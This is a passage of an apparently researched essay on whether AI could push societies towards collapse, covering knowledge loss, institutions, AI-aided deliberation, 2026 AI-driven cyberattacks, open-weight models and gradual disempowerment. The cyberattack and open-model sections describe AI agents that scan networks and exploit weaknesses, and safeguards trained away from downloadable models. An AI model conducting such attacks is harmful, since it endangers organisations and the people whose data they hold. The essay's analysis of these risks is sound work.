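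They also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, for example, are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for knowledge produced by AI in one extension, where the worst outcome is a low stock of knowledge instead of none. But they treat the amount AI contributes as fixed while its advice gets more accurate. If better AI also makes more discoveries, as seems likely, total knowledge could rise even while people learn less.

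The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Consistent with the model, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kallel and El Louadi reply that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company documents, so that knowledge has moved without shrinking. But that move would still weaken coordination, because a solution in a private chat can't become common knowledge.

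Even a severe loss of general knowledge would not by itself be a collapse in Tainter's sense, because organisations might survive it. People also often need less understanding to act together than to choose well. Swedish drivers, for example, could all switch to driving on the right without knowing anything about road safety. The model therefore gives more reason to fear that large groups will plan badly than that they will be unable to carry out their plans.

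### Institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages the shared norms of fields such as medicine and law. They call these norms institutions, as distinct from organisations like hospitals and courts. They say the damage occurs when people use AI as its designers intended, so preventing misuse would not solve the problem.

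In the part of their case about expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI harms an institution whether its output is right or wrong. When the output is right, staff get less practice, and the institution loses the know-how that one employee passes to the next. When it is wrong, staff have to find and repair the mistakes.

They also argue that using AI to make decisions can hide the rules behind them, and people can't challenge or improve a rule they can't see. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, for example, the patient may learn that the cost has gone up but not why. They add that automation removes people who might refuse an order, and give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on.

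Finally, they say AI isolates people. Someone who works mostly with an agreeable machine gets less practice at handling disagreement and may lose respect for colleagues. They cite a survey about "workslop", poor AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half the recipients thought the sender less capable, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy.

If all this is right, it directly supports premise 1, because large groups do so much of their coordinating through such institutions. But in an abstract quoted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with institutions as they ought to be, such as courts that always hold people to account. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all.

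Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", which makes it harder to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. Paul Horwitz, who reviews both papers for the online law journal Jotwell, cites the *New York Times* reporters who revolted against the paper's opinion editor in 2020. Respect for roles and hierarchy had evidently weakened before chatbots were in common use. Horwitz still thinks this objection somewhat misses the point, because the article's strength is its attention to norms, which a tally of harms and benefits could easily leave out. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun.

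Perlman's question matters a great deal for premise 1, which needs a comparison with today's institutions. The workslop survey doesn't provide one, as people presumably also think less of colleagues who send them careless work made without AI. The argument about decisions is stronger, because hidden rules are harder to contest whether people or AI apply them. The argument about expertise is mixed. Hartzog and Silbey say AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaFold. But employees can lose their skills whether or not AI is original, and may lose them faster if it is very good.

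### Helping people agree

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in which AI helped people coordinate. The experiment tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups of people in Britain, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted many group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election based on those rankings picked a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

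The study had 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, which the researchers likened to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. The strongest statements gave weight to minority objections while still following the majority. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

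A 56% preference is only slightly better than an even split, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Still, the language model was a version of Chinchilla, from 2022, and is far weaker than today's models. The more important limit is that members only had to endorse a paragraph, without having to pay for anything or keep a promise afterwards.

Later work has looked at whether the method could be used more widely. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found in a survey experiment in Germany that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation could make it easier to combine mass participation, careful discussion and political equality, which have long been hard to achieve together, because one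 system can serve any number of small groups. They present this as a possibility that still needs testing. Nobody has yet shown that agreement within thousands of five-person groups would lead to agreement across the public.

Ranking systems already work with much larger numbers. On X, users can propose a note to correct a misleading post, and other users rate it. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every time. The published version of the algorithm instead predicts each rating as

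average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people liking notes from their own side. The helpfulness term measures the approval that shared politics can't explain, so a note that one side loves and the other hates scores poorly. X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once such a note appeared, reposts of the misleading post fell by nearly half. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear. Still, the system gives people with opposing politics a shared way to check claims, which is valuable when fakes are widespread and easy to make.

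### Bargaining by AI agents

AI might also help people make deals. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier proposes lowering transaction costs by giving each person an AI agent that knows what they care about and can negotiate with everyone else's agents. Someone who works nights might accept payment for putting up with noisy building work, while a neighbour who hardly minds the noise might ask for nothing. The state would still limit what people could agree to and enforce their agreements.

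*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi et al., 2025) expects AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, and to make some kinds of market practical for the first time. But agents can also cause congestion. If applying for a job takes no effort, every employer may get thousands of applications and learn less from each. The paper leaves the overall effect as an open question.

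Even when AI agents make bargaining easy, people are still tempted to let others pay. Suppose a quieter road surface costs $30,000 and is worth $50 to each of 1,000 households, or $50,000 in total. Each household's agent has a reason to claim that its owner hardly notices the noise, since the owner will enjoy the quiet anyway if the others pay. If many agents do this, nobody resurfaces the road. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when only each person knows what such a project is worth to them, and anyone can refuse to take part, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if bargaining takes no effort. Governments solve this problem with compulsory taxes. Bargaining agents would be most useful for deals among a few parties, or where a government has already settled who owes what to whom.

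### Which kinds of coordination the evidence concerns

The election research and the argument about swarms concern shared facts and, to some extent, common knowledge. The knowledge-collapse model is about whether a group knows enough to choose a good plan. Hartzog and Silbey write mainly about recognised authority.

Most evidence that AI helps coordination concerns reaching agreement. The Habermas Machine helped small groups endorse a text, and Community Notes on X show that large numbers of strangers can agree on a correction. Proposals for AI bargaining agents concern voluntary deals and so far rest mainly on theory.

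Very little of this research covers credible commitments or monitoring, which large groups need when cooperation requires sacrifice. Researchers could test whether people who see more synthetic content become less willing to pay a tax or follow an evacuation order because they expect others not to. So far, there is decent evidence that AI has made shared facts harder to protect, but not that large groups have become worse at acting together.

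## Does AI strengthen small actors more than institutions?

Premise 2 compares how much small actors and institutions gain from AI. Small actors could become far more capable without becoming harder to restrain if police, courts and security agencies improved just as quickly.

The threat to order also depends on what AI helps small actors do. It might help them produce more, disrupt what others are doing, or manage without the state. Producing more does not threaten order by itself, because a designer who can do the work of ten people still needs customers, contracts and roads, and still owes tax. The danger comes from disruption, and from people who stop supporting the state because they no longer need it.

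### Producing more with fewer people

In May 2026 one engineer used AI to do a job that would normally have taken a team. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating the 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes, and the new version passed every test after 11 days. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, about a hundred times as much engineering time. The translation broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them.

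But Sumner worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun and gave him a model it had not yet released. Most people would have to pay for access, which the company could refuse or withdraw. Bun also came with a test suite of more than a million checks, so Claude could quickly find out whether code worked. Someone negotiating a peace agreement or running a hospital has no similarly quick way to test a decision.

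### Managing without the state

Hammond's forecast includes families leaving state schools, neighbourhoods running their own surveillance and AI arbitrators replacing courts. A country can survive a good deal of this, but it gets into trouble if the people who opt out are the ones who fund public services for everyone else. In the United States, the top 1% of earners pay roughly 40% of federal income tax. If AI accountants helped half of them shelter their income from tax, revenue from that tax would fall by about a fifth, even though only one taxpayer in 200 had changed their behaviour.

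There is little sign so far that AI is making small actors independent of the state, and independence would be hard to achieve. AI can replace a tutor or a lawyer more easily than an army. Private arbitration works partly because courts will enforce the result. A rich enclave would also need land, electricity and probably a data centre, all of which a government can find and tax. Small actors may therefore be able to do without many public services long before they can do without the state's protection.

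### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence on disruption is much better, and most of it concerns computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September.

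Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using software built for security testers. In this software, AI agents search a network for weaknesses, try to exploit them and learn from each failure. The agents were faster and more thorough than people and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones may be stealthier.

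Japan has the most striking numbers. A summary of recent data breaches by its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counts 166 reports of unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, so the daily rate in October was about five times September's. The breaches between April and mid-October affected a total of some 260 million people, twice Japan's population, though Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that this total counts many people more than once.

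These figures do not show how much of the rise AI caused, and the regulator's summary does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that AI tools are believed to have helped with many of the breaches, but notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies. A company and its contractor may also both report the same breach, so reports can rise faster than attacks. But the count leaves out banks and telecommunications firms, so the full total is probably higher.

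The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had used AI against government agencies, police forces and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not say how many attacks there had been. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

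This is good evidence that AI has made attacks easier, but weaker evidence that it threatens order, because the damage these agencies describe is mostly stolen data. Even a huge data theft does not stop a government from collecting taxes or hearing cases. Some of the attackers were also not small actors, since the FBI reported that state-sponsored groups were using the same tools as criminals.

### Why attackers gained first

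Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker knows when an attack has worked, which gives an AI agent the same kind of clear signal that Bun's tests gave Claude. A defender often can't tell whether a precaution has prevented anything.

Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad security update can shut down the company it was meant to protect. So someone has to approve each risky change and answer for it. Halvar Flake, who works in computer security, has a maxim that attackers have only technical problems to solve, while a defender's problems are always political. Martin reports that Chismon borrowed it.

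This connects premise 2 to premise 1. A lone attacker can act without anyone's agreement, but a hospital that wants to replace an old system needs its managers, doctors and suppliers to agree on a date and a budget. If AI made large groups worse at acting together, it would weaken defence even if defenders had the better technology.

Governments are trying to speed up defence. Britain is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks. The FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but keep human sign-off on payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Chismon thinks autonomous defence is not yet safe enough to rely on.

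### When defenders catch up

The offence-defence balance is how many resources it takes to do harm compared with preventing or repairing it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the side a technology favours can change as both attackers and defenders invest more. Early investment may help attackers most, while later investment may help defenders most.

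Software flaws show how this can happen. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find each one with probability *a*, and defenders find and fix each one first with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of the same 1,000 flaws, attackers can use the 90 that defenders missed. If each side finds 50%, attackers can use 250, so better tools on both sides have made things worse. At 90% the number falls back to 90, and at 99% it is about 10, so defenders eventually win because they miss so few flaws.

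Some of this already seems to be happening. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent updates.

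But finding a flaw protects only those who install the fix. For a clinic that never updates its computers, *d* is zero however much the software's maker spends. If attackers go from finding 10% of the flaws to 90%, the number they can use against that clinic rises from 100 to 900. Publishing a fix can make the clinic easier to attack, because it shows attackers where to look. People also keep writing new software, which adds new flaws. So the same AI could make a well-run bank safer while making a town hall with outdated software much easier to attack.

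Attackers' tools are improving quickly too. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The "later" stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument may well arrive, but it would do little to help an organisation that takes months to install an update.

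### Models that anyone can download

Access to AI is easier to restrict when it runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, alter it and train away its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. The NCSC partly blamed the low cost of the autumn attacks on "cheap, capable open models" and on people who illegally resell access to closed ones.

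The attack tool ARTEX shows how hard it is to recall software once it has spread. Its developers released it in July 2026 as an open-source program for security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that researchers searching the internet between June and late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Many of the panels may have belonged to legitimate testers.

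Open models help small defenders as well. A charity can run one to check its own systems without sending private data to anyone. Open models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones, which gives software makers a chance to find flaws with a stronger model before most attackers have an equivalent. This helps only those who can fix the flaws before the delay ends.

### A few bad users among many

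Almost everyone who uses AI has no wish to harm anyone. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people gain access and how much each of them can do. If each malicious person makes one attempt a year, the expected harm is

people with access × share who are malicious × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have the skill for some kind of attack and one in 100,000 of them is malicious. If those ten people each make one attempt a year, a fifth of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, the annual damage is $20 million.

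Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 100 million people and doubles the harm per success. There are 1,000 attempts, and with unchanged defences the cost rises to $4 billion. If better defences cut the success rate from 20% to 1%, the cost is $200 million, still ten times the original $20 million. To get back to $20 million, defenders would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

That is a lot to ask, though the NCSC's finding about good security practice suggests large improvements are possible. The share of malicious people among those with the skill to carry out attacks may also fall as access widens, because most people who wanted to use that skill already had it. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors are trying to achieve. Most criminals want money, and those who live by extorting companies have no reason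 to want the economy to collapse.

Averages are less useful when a single success would be a catastrophe. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success that year is about 1%. With 1,000 attempts, it is 63%. To bring it back to 1%, defenders would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

Biological weapons are the usual example of how AI could strengthen small actors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These precautions don't show that the models give novices that help. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and the report concludes that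 it is hard to judge how much these barriers still hold people back. If the barriers fall, defence could be slower than in computing, because vaccinating a population takes longer than updating software.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if people could make them by heating sand in a microwave oven. But they need rare materials and large factories, which governments can monitor.

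Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

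Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. For small actors to cause the devastation, the technology must be easy to get, extremely destructive and hard to defend against. The technology used in the cyberattacks of 2026 met only the first requirement. An engineered pandemic might meet all three, depending on how much expertise it still takes.

A society can also be devastated without collapsing. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The Black Death killed more than 15% of Europeans, but their kingdoms survived.

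The remedies he considers are much stronger global governance and "preventive policing", which at the extreme would mean constant surveillance of everybody. He recognises how dangerous these would be. A government that could stop every lone attacker could probably stop every protest as well, so anyone persuaded by the hypothesis has reason to worry about powerful states too.

### Power for whoever owns the machines

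Many people expect AI to favour large institutions. The best models need enormous data centres, as *All Watched Over* stresses. Governments and large companies also hold more data than anyone else, and governments control the police and the army.

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of some 16 million, along with a huge network of informers. AI can read letters and listen to calls at very low cost. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay published by Georgetown University's security studies review, gives current examples of surveillance, including facial recognition to identify protesters and software that merges government records with data that companies sell. The essay also predicts that AI will concentrate wealth, because office work is easier to automate than manual work. This could weaken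 democracy, since an independent middle class has often pressed for it.

The essay also argues that AI isolates people and floods their conversations with trivial or false content. This worry is similar to premise 1, but it leads to the opposite result. Citizens who can't organise can't oppose their rulers together, so a government that most people dislike may last longer. Weaker coordination among the public causes collapse only if it also weakens the organisations that govern.

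Some of the essay's predictions are doubtful. One is that AI systems may become less accurate as companies cut costs, when they have been improving quickly. The essay also acknowledges that voters and consumers can still push back. But its main point is a serious objection to premise 2, because a person with a laptop may gain a lot from AI and still lose ground to a government that gains more.

### States that need citizens less

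*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need human work and thought to function. This need may matter even more than the deliberate influence of voters and consumers, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

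A state needs people to pay taxes, to staff its police and army, and to write and apply its laws. AI could reduce all three needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If workers who earn a tenth of all wages emigrate or refuse to pay, it loses 8% of its revenue, so it has reason to keep them content. If taxes on AI profits grow until wages supply only 10% of revenue, a government that loses the same workers loses only 1% of its revenue.

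Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments tend to be less answerable to the public, and can use the money to keep elites and soldiers loyal. Rulers also know that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated security forces would remove that restraint too. A government with enough surveillance might also break up a protest movement before it organised anything.

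If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken people's position further, because companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge may lose to those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

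The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in most rich countries pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest established political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that Norway still needs human police and officials, whereas a fully automated state would not. No such state has existed, so historical examples can't show who is right.

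Gradual disempowerment is almost the reverse of collapse in Tainter's sense, because an automated state could have more offices, rules and controls than any state today. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful regimes have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs, because they depended on those people. An automated state might neglect its citizens and survive. In the worst version, people can't afford land, energy or food in a booming economy run largely by and for AI. This would count as a societal collapse under the definition Steel and colleagues propose if most people went without food or security and the loss was hard to reverse, even though society had become no simpler.

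### Both at once

AI could strengthen both small actors and large institutions, because causing disruption and keeping control require different things. An attacker only needs to get past a particular defence. If a hospital doesn't improve its computer security, last year's open model may be enough to break in, even if the government has a far better one. But controlling a country depends on being stronger than any rival, so having the best models and the most computing power matters a great deal.

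Attackers might therefore keep breaking into schools, clinics and small firms while nobody could seriously challenge the state. The attacks would also give the government a reason to watch people more closely. The state would become "absent" in Bullock and colleagues' sense only if disruption reduced its ability to collect taxes, keep order and enforce its decisions faster than AI improved that ability. The 2026 attacks reached government networks, but nobody has shown that they had this effect.

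AI's effect may also differ between countries. A rich government with its own data centres could tighten its control, while a poor government that runs old software and cannot hire security staff could lose what control it has.

The two trends may also make each other more dangerous. When many companies share one cloud provider, an attacker who breaks into it can harm them all, as has happened in Japan. A state that replaced thousands of officials with a few AI systems would face a similar risk. It might be much better at stopping ordinary attacks, but if an attack succeeded, or a small group inside the government took over the systems, fewer people would be left who could refuse an order or do the work by hand.

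## Complexity: when solving problems costs more than it returns

Premise 3 is that AI could push a society past a breaking point. Tainter's theory of collapse is the best-known account of how complexity could create such a point. He treats complexity as an investment. People set up offices, armies and rules to solve problems, but the returns shrink as complexity grows. AI could raise or lower those returns.

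### Tainter's theory

Societies usually respond to bad harvests, invasions, riots and other problems by adding something, perhaps a new kind of specialist, a tax or another layer of officials. This often works. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, says people are on balance better off for having grown complex, and points to the rise in health and lifespan over the past two centuries.

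But whatever people add takes labour, money or energy, both to set up and to maintain for as long as they keep it. They also tend to try the easiest solutions first. A village that floods will dig a ditch before it builds a dam. Later solutions therefore tend to take more resources and achieve less, which economists call diminishing marginal returns.

Suppose each official in a kingdom eats one sack of grain a year. The first ten organise irrigation and add 100 sacks to the harvest. The next ten settle disputes over water and add 40. Another ten check their colleagues' work and add 8. Together, the thirty officials still seem worthwhile, because they add 148 sacks and eat only 30. But the last ten eat 10 sacks and add 8, so the kingdom would have two more sacks without them.

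Complexity also creates problems. Tainter borrows an example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which officials close a tax loophole, advisers find another, and both sides keep hiring specialists. People can also come to see benefits as entitlements. Once a Roman crowd was used to free grain, an emperor had to spend more to win more loyalty, and he risked a riot if he stopped the grain.

Diminishing returns use up a society's reserves, though they do not bring it down by themselves. A government that once stored grain or silver for emergencies starts spending those reserves on running costs, so it has to meet the next drought or invasion out of its current budget. If this raises the yearly chance of a disaster it can't survive from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one in a century rises from about 10% to 63%.

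Meanwhile, farmers who pay higher taxes for worse roads and weaker borders may decide they would do better living more simply on their own. Some provinces break away. Elsewhere, people stop caring whether the government survives. Tainter notes that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman Empire put up little resistance to invaders.

In this theory, people stop acting together on a large scale because the benefits no longer justify the resources it takes, even if they are as good at it as before. So AI could contribute to this kind of collapse even if premise 1 were false, by increasing the resources that complexity requires or reducing its benefits. This argument is different from the one about lost coordination, although a society that coordinates badly presumably also gets less from the resources it uses.

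### How Rome paid for its empire

Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. At first, conquest more than paid for itself. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the Macedonian king's treasury and could stop taxing themselves. In 130 BCE, annexing Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, doubled the state's budget. But Rome gained this plunder only once, and then had to govern and defend each province for centuries.

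Augustus, the first emperor, largely gave up expansion. The government then relied mostly on farm taxes, which barely covered its ordinary costs. It rarely borrowed, and its fixed tax rates were hard to raise in a crisis, so it depended on whatever earlier emperors had saved.

Those savings could disappear quickly. Antoninus Pius left 675 million denarii, the main silver coin, when he died in 161 CE. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced long wars with Germanic tribes and a plague that killed up to a third of the people in some areas. The wars used up the surplus, so he auctioned imperial valuables, imposed new taxes and put less silver in the coins.

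Many emperors used this last method. The denarius averaged 92% silver under Nero (54–68) and 58% under Septimius Severus (193–211). If the coins had weighed the same, the silver in 100 of Nero's would have made about 157 of Severus's. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235, but prices rose too. The price of a slave went from 500 denarii in the 180s to 2,500 under the Severan dynasty.

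The Roman Empire nearly fell apart between 235 and 284, when it had at least 27 recognised emperors and rivals killed one another almost continually. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it by making the government much larger. They increased the army from about 400,000 men to between 500,000 and 600,000, conscripted labour and told people what jobs to do. The government could make one village pay another's taxes. By Diocletian's time it preferred to collect taxes in goods or bullion, because its coins were almost worthless.

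All this spending brought in no new wealth. Tainter argues that it only preserved what the empire already had, and that the taxes that funded it stopped the population from recovering from earlier plagues. Peasants abandoned their farms to escape these taxes, which left fewer people to pay them. The government came to rely on Germanic troops. When it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy in 476.

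### Other explanations of Rome's fall

Scholars have proposed many other explanations for Rome's fall. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) mentions a count of about 210 theories. Invasion is the most obvious. Edward Gibbon blamed a loss of civic virtue, and the historian Arnold Toynbee blamed a ruling minority that stopped solving problems and merely gave orders.

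Sabin Roman objects that the empire had survived invasions, plagues and class conflict before, so none of them can explain why it fell when it did. His objection is a good reason to ask what had made the empire fragile, but it isn't decisive, because some invasions do more damage than others. When the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the western government lost some of its richest farmland and most valuable taxes. Even a government with healthy finances might have struggled to survive that.

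The eastern half of the Roman Empire complicates Tainter's argument. It inherited much the same army, offices and taxes as the western half, but lasted until 1453. It was also richer, and its capital was easier to defend. Its survival can still fit Tainter's theory, since a richer society can support more complexity. But then wealth and geography explain a lot of the difference between the two halves, which leaves less for complexity to explain.

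Bardi and colleagues suggest another cause, the exhaustion of Rome's mines. If the silver was running out, emperors would have had to debase their coins however efficiently they governed. Both explanations predict debasement, so the coins are weaker evidence for Tainter's than they first appear.

Bardi and colleagues model society as a food chain in which the economy lives off natural resources and the bureaucracy lives off the economy. The model produces diminishing returns like those Tainter describes, and in some cases a rapid collapse. Cutting the bureaucracy afterwards does not restore the earlier returns, which makes sense if society has already used up the resources that produced them.

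Byzantium shows that simplifying can work when a society still has resources. Its emperors halved soldiers' pay in 616 and again around 659, then gave soldiers farmland in place of most of their wages. Tainter says the soldiers fought better for their own farms, and the empire nearly doubled in size after 840. But simplifying may require a strong government. Roman and Palmer (2019) modelled the Roman Empire's army and coinage in *Growth and Decline*, and argue that the policies needed to prevent its decline would have required a high degree of central control.

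### A model of the spiral

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's theory into a simulation. It begins with 400 labourers who produce energy, and random links between them. Some later become administrators. An administrator produces nothing, but makes every labourer they are linked to more productive. The society's total energy is

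*E* = *R*(*N*<sub>L</sub> + *N*<sub>C</sub><sup>φ</sup>)

Here *N*<sub>L</sub> is the number of labourers without an administrator and *N*<sub>C</sub> is the number with one. The exponent φ is greater than 1 and measures how much coordination helps. *R* is the energy available to harvest, which is usually close to 1, but sometimes a shock makes it much lower.

Whenever energy per head falls below what people need, the society appoints one more administrator. In the basic version, administrators never go back to being labourers.

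If φ = 1.05, *R* = 1 and each person needs 1 unit, the 400 labourers produce just enough without administrators, 400 units. If 20 of them become administrators and coordinate the other 380, output rises to 380<sup>1.05</sup>, or about 511. Every labourer now has an administrator, so appointing more only reduces the number of labourers. With 60 administrators, output is about 455, and with more than about 99, it is lower than with none.

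(Twenty administrators could reach everybody only if people had a lot of links. When each pair of people has a 2% chance of a link, as in many of the simulations, 20 administrators reach about a third of the others and output is only about 415.)

The shocks turn this into a spiral. With 20 administrators and everyone coordinated, *R* has to drop below about 0.78 before the society runs short, which happens in about one step in 40. With 60 administrators, a drop below 0.88 is enough, which happens in about one step in seven. With more than 99 administrators, the society runs short even in a good year. It then appoints another administrator at every step until nobody is left to do the work.

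Schunck and colleagues found that φ, the productivity of coordinated labour, had more influence on survival than any other factor they focused on. A minimum number of links between people also helped, but links beyond that minimum made little difference.

In the journal version, Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) replaced φ with a multiplier and gave larger workforces diminishing returns. The figures above don't apply to the new equation, but the main finding still holds. Productivity among coordinated workers remained "the dominant factor" in how long the society survived.

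People could also avoid collapse by occasionally swapping roles at random. An average of one swap per step among the 400 people was enough to stop administrators from taking over completely. But in one simulation with more frequent swaps, slightly over half the people ended up as administrators, and energy per head was about half of what they needed. This society still counts as having survived because nobody in the model can starve.

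Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that collapse is "hardwired" into the basic version of the simulation, because administrators never return to productive work. The simulation therefore shows only how a series of appointments, each a response to a real shortage, could lead to collapse if people can't reverse them, not that real societies are heading for collapse.

### Putting AI into the equation

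The 2021 equation can be used to illustrate AI's possible effects, although Schunck and colleagues did not apply their model to AI. Suppose AI makes administration more productive, for example by helping officials spot errors or match patients with hospital beds, raising φ from 1.05 to 1.10. Or suppose AI creates new problems, such as fraud and cyberattacks, that reduce *R* by 15% at every step. The table shows what happens to the society with 20 administrators and everybody else coordinated.

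| Effect of AI | Output in a year without shocks | Chance that a step adds an administrator | Administrators at which the spiral can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511 | 2.5% | about 99 |
| Better administration | 688 | 0.03% | about 168 |
| New problems | 435 | 29% | about 49 |
| Both | 585 | 0.3% | about 131 |

When both effects occur, the benefit of better administration easily outweighs the harm from new problems, but only because of the numbers chosen. Raising φ by 0.05 makes 380 coordinated workers about 35% more productive. If AI improved administration by much less, the new problems could outweigh the benefit.

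The equation also assumes that each new administrator leaves the society with one fewer worker. AI could do much of the paperwork without taking anyone from other work, so complexity would require less labor. This is probably the most hopeful possibility under Tainter's theory.

But if AI makes complexity easier to manage, people may create more of it. In Olson's example, AI could help advisers find loopholes in minutes and help officials draft rules to close them just as quickly. The tax code might then grow until nobody could follow it without AI. The extra work might also strain the administrative capacity of public offices.

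AI could also make leaving a state more attractive, even while improving the state's services. Suppose a town pays 30 in tax for state services it values at 40, a net benefit of 10. On its own, it could spend 20 to provide services worth 25, a net benefit of 5, so it stays. Now suppose AI raises the value of the state's services to 44 and cuts the town's cost of providing its own to 8. The net benefit of staying rises to 14, but that of leaving rises to 17, so the town has a reason to leave.

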